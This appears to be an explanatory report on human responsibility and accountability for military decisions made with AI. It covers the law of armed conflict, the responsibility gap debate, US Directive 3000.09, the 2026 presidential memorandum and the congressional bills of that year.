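# Human responsibility for military decisions made with AI: what the United States, China and other states have committed to

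## What it means to stay responsible for a decision made with AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets, plan attacks and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Governments that field such tools usually promise that a human will stay responsible for the use of force. This can mean that an officer must approve every attack, that a commander may have to answer in court for a bad one, or only that the government will not blame the computer.

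Human responsibility is the duty of an identifiable person to make or own a decision, whatever tools went into it. Accountability comes afterwards, when somebody with the power to do so makes that person explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong or unlawful. An officer who approves a strike is responsible for it from that moment, even if nobody ever investigates and the officer never has to account for it. In armed forces, responsibility and accountability both run along the chain of command, from political leaders through commanders down to operators.

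International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets such a person's duties. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings, and must take feasible precautions, above all by verifying the target. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness, and that they, not the system they use, have the duty to comply. States accept this. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treat it as common ground that nobody can transfer legal responsibility to a machine.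 A government that promises only this has therefore promised very little. States disagree about what the human has to know and do.

### Tools that advise and weapons that select

The ICRC (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a system does not have to contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or plans but leaves the decision to attack to a person.

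An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a fighter will attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

The same equipment can serve as a decision-support tool or an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. A decision-support tool can also become an autonomous weapon in effect, without any change of setting, if its operators approve whatever appears on the screen. The tendency behind this is what psychologists call automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking.

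A system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each attack before the system can carry it out. Human control is a broader term for people's ability to understand, direct, limit and stop a system. States disagree on how much of it is necessary. The American standard for autonomous weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require a person to approve each attack.

### One air strike, step by step

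*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) opens with an imagined strike. An AI system scanning satellite images flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat signature and pattern of activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, but it is a shelter for displaced families.

In an army with a formal targeting process, many people would consider that building first. A training guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the process into six phases. In the first, before anyone knows about the building, political leaders and the force commander decide the campaign's aim, such as cutting the enemy's supply of ammunition. AI has had little direct part in this decision so far, though computer-assisted wargames may influence it.

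AI does much more in the next stage, target development. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) says decision-support systems are now used mostly for planning, targeting and evaluating attacks. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) separates two jobs within this work that people often treat as one. Intelligence-processing software goes through raw material and marks what may matter, while target-nomination software recommends a specific building as a target. An analyst decides whether to believe the mark. A targeting team searches for embassies, hospitals and schools nearby, then decides whether to put the building on the target list. But the software has already shaped what they look at. They may never see a building it ranks low, and a building it ranks high is already labelled, for example as a "weapons store", when they see it.

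Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the damage. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for matching munitions to targets, and some commentators expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping the infrastructure around a target. The planners decide what to present to the commander.

Legal review and approval follow. A 2026 article in the defence journal War on the Rocks explains that, in British doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser on whether it should, since a lawful strike may still wreck ceasefire talks or split a coalition. The commander makes the decision, and from then on one identifiable officer is responsible for the attack.

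How much that officer can judge depends on time and information. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, presents a scenario with the reader as commander. A partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. A partner's intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has built the file over sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. War on the Rocks reaches a similar figure for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, where a thousand strikes in twenty-four hours meant an average of one about every eighty-six seconds. This interval doesn't measure how long anyone deliberated, since twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target. But careful review at that pace needs many reviewers or much preparation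 beforehand.

Aircrew or remote operators carry out the attack, and AI can help them find and follow the target. If a pilot sees children in the yard, the duty of precaution requires the pilot to break off the attack. With an autonomous weapon, no person takes a last look before the strike, so the person who releases it has to foresee what it may encounter during its flight.

In the final phase, analysts work out what the strike hit, perhaps with software that compares images from before and after. Somebody must then decide whether to investigate a report of dead civilians, because accountability cannot begin without that decision.

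A different legal check should take place long before any of this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges the states that have joined it to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This plainly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun point out that it is less clear whether it covers decision-support software, but the ICRC argues that tools which influence how a force uses its weapons count as "methods" and need review. The Cove also raises the question, which does not arise with rifles, of whether an update to the underlying model should trigger a new review.

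### Three legal routes after a wrong strike

On 7 May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about fifteen. The case involved no AI, but it shows how the law deals with a civilian building on a target list. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed what had gone wrong. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement directorate. An intelligence officer had its street address but no map that showed it, so he used land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate location. The people reviewing the target checked the coordinates against databases but did not question how the officer had got them. The check could not have revealed the mistake because, according to CIA testimony of 1999, the databases still listed the embassy's address from before 1996, although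 American officials had since visited the new building. Another intelligence officer came to suspect a mistake very late, but the warning never reached anyone senior enough to stop the strike.

Put an image-recognition model in place of the officer with the maps, and the result is close to Scharf and Bazzy's shelter.

A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its armed forces and must make reparation for them, whether or not any individual has been found guilty. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI creates no special problem for state responsibility, because a commander always authorises the use of the weapon and acts for the state.

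Responsibility is hardest to establish when a commander makes an honest mistake. Pacholska imagines villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes, towards a military base. A defence system marks them as a threat, human sentries confirm it, and the commander gives the order to fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, she finds it defensible to say that the attack did not breach the principle of distinction, since that principle forbids *directing* attacks at civilians. An arbitral commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia (2005) and the English High Court (2017) both read an element of intent into the rule. Other scholars hold that the rule is objective, so a mistake breaches it too. But an attacker who could have checked and did not has breached the duty of precaution, whatever he believed.

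After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States apologised, accepted full responsibility, and agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999) describes the offer to the victims as *ex gratia*, meaning a payment without admission of a legal duty. Pacholska warns against reading much into the label, because states also make such payments for obvious violations. The victims got money but no ruling on whether the strike was lawful. If a strike relied on an AI system's recommendation, the argument would be about whether it was reasonable to do so without an independent check, and the answer ought to depend on what the force knew about the system's error rate.

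*The commander's responsibility for subordinates.* A superior can be criminally liable for crimes he did not order. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) lists three elements: the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know of it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them. In the Belgrade case, the committee thought it wrong to pursue senior leaders, because officials of another agency had given them false information. There was also no evident crime by a subordinate for them to prevent.

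AI makes the first element harder to establish. Software is not a subordinate in the legal sense, and it cannot commit a crime because it has no guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and to count developers and procurement officers among the commanders. Coco is doubtful, because control over a weapon differs in kind from control over people, and the doctrine presupposes that somebody below the commander has committed a crime. Coco has the stronger argument under current law, and Scharf and Bazzy's approach remains a proposal. A superior can still be liable under the doctrine for letting human subordinates criminally misuse the software.

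*Individual criminal liability* applies to the person who made the decision, but only if that person had the required state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, which means that the accused intended to cause the result or was aware that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, meaning that the accused foresaw the possibility of civilian victims and accepted it. Negligence is not enough under either standard.

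The Belgrade committee held that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and it advised against any investigation. Its stated reasons cover the aircrew and the senior leaders, but not the officer who got the building's location wrong. He had used an unsuitable method, which looks like negligence. The only consequences for individuals were that the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

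Coco works through a case with AI in which the choice of standard decides the outcome. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although it has mistaken civilians for combatants before, and it destroys a school. Under the tribunal's standard, the general could be guilty for having known the risk and taken it. Under the ICC's, a prosecutor would have to show something close to certainty. Marta Bo's research, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, found that even the lower standard would not be met in most settings where people and machines share the work, because the machine changes what the human perceives and understands. An operator influenced by automation bias, which Coco examined in earlier work, may sincerely see no risk to accept. Another obstacle is that the United States, China, Russia and Israel have not joined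 the ICC, so prosecution of their soldiers depends mostly on their own courts.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than gaps in statutes. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does because the operator controls it, knowing how it behaves and being able to act otherwise. If the machine is faulty, the manufacturer is responsible instead. But a machine that learns changes its rules of behaviour with experience after it leaves the factory, and nobody can fully predict or inspect those rules. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer then has the control that justified blaming them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

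Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender, and he went through the candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs.
- The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose this target and could not have predicted the choice. To blame the officer anyway would be unfair.
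- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it is meaningless.

Sparrow's moral premise was that fighting justly requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths. If nobody can be, using the weapon is wrong.

The argument depends on how unpredictable the machine is. Pacholska limits the hard case to systems that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, which she regarded as hypothetical in 2022. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe a more immediate source of unpredictability. They call it "emergent behaviour", in which parts of a complex battle-management system interact in ways that nobody programmed, and the system supplies bad intelligence or aims inaccurately. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, extends the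 responsibility gap to decision support, because a human who relies on an algorithm may lack a guilty mind, just as the algorithm does.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller is not persuaded by this. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply to him, reports his view that a soldier who kills civilians by honest mistake commits no war crime either, so a machine's accident doesn't let anyone escape punishment the law would otherwise impose. The Belgrade case supports him on criminal law, but his comparison leaves out what can be done after a mistake. Investigators could reconstruct the human error, down to the navigation technique, and the agency could discipline people and correct its procedures. That kind of learning becomes much harder if no one can follow how a model arrived at a target. One faulty model can also repeat its error across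 a whole target list.

A more direct reply blames the officer for the earlier decision to field a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict, even though the officer did not choose the surrendering soldiers as a target. Most people reason this way about someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground. The reply seems morally right to the extent that the officer knew, or should have found out, how the system behaves. It fits present criminal law less well, because it punishes risk-taking and the ICC's general standard requires more than that. This has led to proposals to change the law. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes Luciano Floridi's suggestion that those who design, deploy or supervise a system share strict or risk-based liability if they were aware of foreseeable harm. Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary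 through which a person commits the crime. Coco finds this unnecessary, since a weapon is simply an instrument and its user the direct perpetrator.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, treat the problem as one of design and set two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", every outcome must lead back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. A commander who has ninety seconds to decide, using a model built by strangers, may give formal approval and still fail the tracing condition if nobody has taught him where the model goes wrong. The two conditions do not prove that gaps in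 responsibility never occur, but they give a test for finding them before deployment and a reason to hold back a system that fails.

### Law, policy and promises

Commitments to human responsibility come in three forms, and their wording often makes it unclear which form they take. The first is law. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, and customary law binds all states. The United States and Israel, for example, have not ratified Additional Protocol I, but both are subject to the customary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. A breach gives other states a legal claim and may expose individuals to prosecution.

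Internal military policy is an order from a government or defence ministry to its own people. It can specify tests, training and signatures far more exactly than a treaty can, and a soldier who ignores it risks discipline. But the government that issued it can rewrite or waive it, and foreign states and victims usually cannot enforce it. Policies also differ between allies who share the same law. In The Cove's scenario, the Australian commander using a partner's tool has to ask the legal officer whose standard applies.

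A political commitment is a public, legally non-binding promise by a state. A state that breaks one damages its reputation and perhaps loses the goodwill of others that made the same promise. If the commitment repeats an existing legal duty, that duty still binds the state, but the commitment adds nothing enforceable.

Five questions put a treaty rule, a ministry's order and a diplomatic promise on the same footing:

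1. Who is answerable? "Humans" is a weaker answer than a named post in the chain of command.
2. What must that person do before the use of force? The duty may be to approve each attack, to verify the target independently, or merely to have set up the system with care.
3. Whom does the commitment bind? It may cover one ministry, a whole government or many states, and it may apply to autonomous weapons while leaving out the software that proposes targets.
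4. Who checks? An inspector inside the same ministry, a parliament, a court and a foreign government have very different access and very different reasons to look.
5. What follows a breach? The possibilities run from prosecution and compensation through a reprimand to nothing at all.

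## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American commitment on human responsibility is an internal military policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It applies to the whole department, including the armed services and the combatant commands that run operations. It sets standards for design, testing and training, and requires some weapons to pass a review by senior officials, but it bans no type of weapon. President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but six months later no new text is public.

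### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a "specific target group".

A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. Suppose an operator sees six tanks on a road and fires a missile that selects one of the six by itself. The missile is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the group. If the operator instead tells the missile to search a valley and hit any tank of that model, it is working as an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose those particular tanks. The missile and its software could be the same in both cases.

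The classification of "fire and forget" munitions, which home in on a target without further guidance from the crew, also depends on how they are used. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A commander generally needs specific approval before using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one.

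Definitions that depend so heavily on intended use are open to dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, and favors updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them.

### What "appropriate" judgment requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

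A commander can exercise judgment well before an attack. For example, a commander might establish that a stretch of sea is free of civilian shipping, choose a class of enemy vessel as the target, set a boundary and a time limit, and launch a missile that finds a ship of that class on its own. Nobody approves the attack on that particular ship, but the missile could still meet the American standard if reviewers thought the earlier decisions were enough. The directive provides for this kind of use by requiring a weapon to finish its engagement within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator.

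A human-in-the-loop rule would forbid that missile. It would not necessarily improve other decisions, because an officer who approves every target after a glance at a screen satisfies the rule. The American standard partly addresses this problem. It requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained to exercise judgment, and to make sure that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions. The controls must show clearly what the system will do and what the operator has to do. This comes close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracing" condition, which requires at least one person who understands the system and can fairly take the blame. The standard's weakness is that the department decides for itself how much judgment is appropriate, so outsiders have no fixed minimum to hold it to.

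People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons have a separate duty to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. This covers commanders as well as operators. Most of it repeats duties they already have. "Appropriate care" might add to these, but the directive does not define that term either.

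The department also accepts that some attacks will go wrong. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and points out that the lowest possible risk would mean never engaging a target. This is reasonable, since no weapon is free of error, but the directive sets no error rate and lets officials decide what is acceptable.

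### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three officials before formal development begins and again before the department fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

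At the first review, the officials examine the weapon's design and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, they need evidence from tests that assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including the enemy's likely countermeasures, and showed that engineers can quickly reprogram it to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

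The directive requires a new review if a later change to a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Smaller updates need appropriate testing. For weapons, these rules answer the question raised in The Cove about software updates.

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
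- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they aim at equipment and not people;
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

The second group shows why some weapons are exempt. An incoming missile may leave no time for a person to approve each shot, and shooting at it is less likely to kill a civilian than firing into a town. The Patriot air-defence system seems to belong to this group when it protects a staffed base in auto-fire mode. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's standards on design, testing and care.

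In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review. Any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can request a waiver. The design rule, the testing rules and the duty of care still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require a later review, so a weapon could enter service in an emergency and remain in use afterwards.

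### Is an operator always in the loop?

An unnamed defence official described the policy differently in June 2026. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that the department "maintains in Directive 3000.09" that an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive does not require an operator to approve every attack, and the phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in it. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation, and such weapons can enter service through its review procedure.

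The official may have meant that American forces have always kept a person in the loop so far, which they could have done without a rule requiring it. But a directive is not evidence of what crews have done, and "always" is wrong if a crew has ever let a Patriot fire in automatic mode. Or the official may have meant only that a person switches the weapon on. Every autonomous weapon has a human in the loop in that sense, so the assurance would not exclude any of them.

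The same official also promised a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions" but did not define which decisions are critical. The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. This third part of the statement does fit the directive. But a commander can be responsible for an attack that no person individually approved.

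### Software that proposes targets

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On an ordinary reading, it does not cover software that ranks buildings and sends the list to an analyst.

The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify potential targets, cue them to an operator or prioritize selected targets. Its rules on testing, training and clear controls therefore apply when a missile launcher's own computer performs these tasks. Because of the exclusion, they do not apply when a separate program at headquarters performs the same tasks, even though that program may influence many more attacks than one launcher could.

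In Scharf and Bazzy's imagined strike, software labels a shelter as a weapons store. If an officer approved the target, the directive might cover the missile that hit the shelter, but it would not cover the software that mislabeled it. Nor would the directive require anyone to test the software against decoys or teach analysts when to distrust it. The law of war would still bind the officer, and the Pentagon's AI principles, discussed in the next section, extend beyond weapons.

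One argument for the exclusion is that a person must act on the software's output before a strike happens. Another is that a rule covering all military software would include maps and logistics programs that have little to do with killing. Automation bias weakens the first argument, and the second is a reason to write a narrower rule for targeting software. The boundary between targeting software and autonomous weapons will also become harder to draw as more forces connect such software directly to weapons. If software chose a target and sent it to a launcher that fired by itself, the network would look like an autonomous weapon, even if neither part did alone. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's general dictionary and does not discuss such networks.

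### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the "Secretary of War", the administration's title for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 90 days to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and called for yearly reviews after that.

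The one-sentence order for the update requires the new directive to fit the memorandum's general policy and to provide for the "deliberate adoption" of AI while preserving the chain of command and commanders' authority over operations. Trump did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the standard of human judgment or the senior review. The term "human oversight" appears only once in the memorandum, in an accusation that America's competitors have little regard for it.

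A paragraph headed "Accountability" makes commanders, directors and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met" at every level of command. The obligations are those in the two sentences before it. Agencies must not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and their use of it must respect civil liberties, the Constitution and Americans' privacy. The clause would plainly cover a commander who let an AI system spy unlawfully on Americans, but it does not expressly cover one who approved an attack on a shelter abroad because software had mislabelled it.

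Other parts of the memorandum are broader. Agencies must ensure that AI systems comply with applicable laws and policies, which would include the law of war, and that they are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. The introduction praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". None of these passages names a person who must answer for a strike. Commanders already have that responsibility under the law of war and the 2023 directive, and the memorandum does not remove it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) nonetheless lists clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims.

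The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, called even the memorandum's civil-liberties language "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum also contains the usual clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that drew on The Washington Post, reported that the new version was still not public at the end of that month. No text had appeared by early December. Hegseth may have issued one internally, since the memorandum did not require publication. Outsiders still have only the 2023 version and cannot tell whether its review procedure or its standard of judgment still applies.

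### The dispute over speed

The administration thinks American forces have adopted AI too slowly. In the memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warned that competitors were fielding AI and autonomous systems. He argued that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, and he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

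Hegseth has pushed in the same direction. In January 2026 he called for an "AI-first" force, and in September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials setting up the command want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. They wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not pass the legislation they sought.

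Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS a more modest reason for revising the rules often. He said a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, and the people writing it have to consider what adversaries will bring to battle. This is a good argument for annual review, but it does not settle whether the next version should be looser or stricter.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected a week after the memorandum appeared. His letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), is mostly about the safety of American troops and their access to foreign bases. He wrote that a hasty update that weakened safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. He added that an adversary who understood this could manipulate a poorly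 tested weapon to cause such an incident.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. Two of them concerned AI decision-support systems, which the directive does not currently cover. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire resulting from a system's targeting recommendations, and which staff were dealing with the risk such systems pose to civilians. He had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. He told the site he also had a political worry, that killing and going to war would both become easier if AI takes people out of the decision to kill.

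Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official under President Joe Biden, was less concerned about the update. He told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first. His trust makes sense because soldiers are the first to suffer when a weapon is unreliable. It is less reassuring about the safety of civilians far from the front, who have no say in choosing the weapon.

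Neither side can prove its case while the new text is secret. Gallego was objecting to cuts that might not happen, and the administration has not shown in the memorandum that any particular step in the directive causes needless delay. The directive already exempts defences against sudden attack, where a few seconds matter most, and allows a waiver in an emergency.

### A new targeting doctrine

The directive covers weapons. The procedures for choosing targets are in a separate publication on joint targeting, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the revised version and reported on it that June, in an article that NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised version is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

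A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that it keeps a human in the loop for critical operational decisions, that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", and that commanders are in charge of every decision. On the day Bloomberg's report appeared, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents for commanders and promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

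These assurances from Hegseth's department do not flatly contradict the doctrine, because they describe current practice, and people initiate actions today according to the doctrine too. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon. But the assurances do not commit the department to continuing its current practice, which its own planners expect to change.

The 2023 directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that starts an attack while a person watches, ready to stop it. The department has long exempted some of these weapons from senior review, but only for defence against equipment. The doctrine considers a similar arrangement for targeting in general, where a target may be a building with people inside. If the AI is part of the weapon, the three officials would have to approve it unless they obtained a waiver. If the AI is separate software,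 the directive might not apply.

The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but Bloomberg found none in the document. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders, whatever tools they use, remain responsible for complying with the law of war and for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area.

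### The rules before Congress

Congress could stop the department from rewriting parts of the directive by making them law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but sets conditions on them.

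The draft would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the 2023 directive only requires that weapons allow them to. The draft would also require systems to be designed and used in ways that enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism.

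The department would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets. These records would give investigators a better chance of reconstructing an AI system's error, as they did the human error behind the Belgrade embassy bombing. However, a record of a model's output does not always explain that output. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses so that units could learn from one another's experience.

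The draft largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The bill (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) covers any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department uses, with some exemptions. Officials would have to sort these systems by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to civilians and the department's personnel. If the final law kept that scope, it could close the directive's gap on targeting software.

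Parts of the draft come from another bill, by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) presents his provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Under the more cautious wording of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (Office of Senator Kelly, 2026), the power to supervise, intervene in or end an attack guarantees human responsibility "when appropriate given system design". A department that designed a system to work without supervision could try to rely on those words.

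Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's draft would in effect ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The ban is weaker than the headline suggests because it depends on the same undefined word as the directive. The draft lists what a system must make possible but, as NOTUS noted, does not define that judgment. An officer could therefore have a stop button and a full set of data without knowing what to check.

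Three members of the House of Representatives proposed something more concrete in July. Their Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, first reported in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The requirement would last five years and exempt missile defence. If a commander had checked Scharf and Bazzy's shelter this way, somebody might have found the families. The bill's general rule on lethal force is weaker. It would accept any one of "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and oversight need not include approving an attack.

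None of this was law by early December 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate never debated its own, because a procedural vote to take it up failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. A November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout* (2026), reported that committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bills lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

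Negotiators may be close to a compromise on the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that people familiar with the talks expected the final package within days, and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. It is not yet public whether the negotiators have kept the Senate's rules on human judgment. The House bill has its own provisions on the subject, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes as requiring updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

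### The five questions

1. *Who is answerable?* The directive gives a better answer than "humans". It names the posts that approve a weapon, and places a duty on everyone who authorises, directs or operates it. It does not settle how blame divides among them if an approved weapon kills the wrong people.

2. *What must that person do before the use of force?* Commanders and operators must take appropriate care and obey the law. They do not have to approve each attack or verify each target independently. The most exact duties come earlier and fall on those who design, test and review the weapon.

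3. *Whom does the commitment bind?* It binds the Department of Defense and no other part of the American government, so an armed drone operated by the CIA would be outside it. It also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and, on an ordinary reading, stand-alone targeting software.

4. *Who checks?* Other officials in the same department do, and the directive gives no role to Congress, a court or a foreign government. The most independent of them is probably the director of operational test and evaluation, who judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight work in realistic conditions. The Senate draft would give the office more to do, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

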